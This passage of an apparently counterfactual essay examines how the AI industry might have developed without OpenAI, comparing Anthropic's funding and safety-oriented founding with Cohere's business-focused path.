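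The technology would probably have arrived without OpenAI. The researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release their chatbot, and started Character.AI. They opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so some company was going to show people what language models could do. Without OpenAI, companies might have taken longer to spend as much on making the models larger. A delay of one to three years seems reasonable, though nobody can check it.

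### Anthropic without the ties

Anthropic's founders, investors and stated purpose all had close links to people who had worried about AGI for years. Without OpenAI, the founders would not have had the same company to leave. If OpenAI had existed without the safety network, Dario Amodei and his colleagues might still have left, because researchers who could build large language models had become valuable.

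Cohere is a useful comparison for Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer at Google, co-founded it in 2019 to sell language models to businesses. It had raised about $170 million by early 2022. Without the money from Bankman-Fried's companies, Anthropic would have raised about $204 million by April 2022, not far from Cohere's total. Tallinn led part of the rest, so subtracting Bankman-Fried's money doesn't remove every tie to the networks. The comparison suggests that a group with Amodei's experience could have started a company with ordinary venture money, but would have had to train smaller models, give up more control or find another very large investor.

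Such a company would probably have behaved more like Cohere, which focuses on business customers and whose founder has been sceptical of talk of AI causing human extinction. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its first chatbot, for a time promised to pause its work if necessary, and let an independent trust elect most of its board. The networks probably had more influence on what kind of company Amodei's group founded than on whether they founded one, and Bankman-Fried's money determined how quickly it could compete with OpenAI, which they had left.
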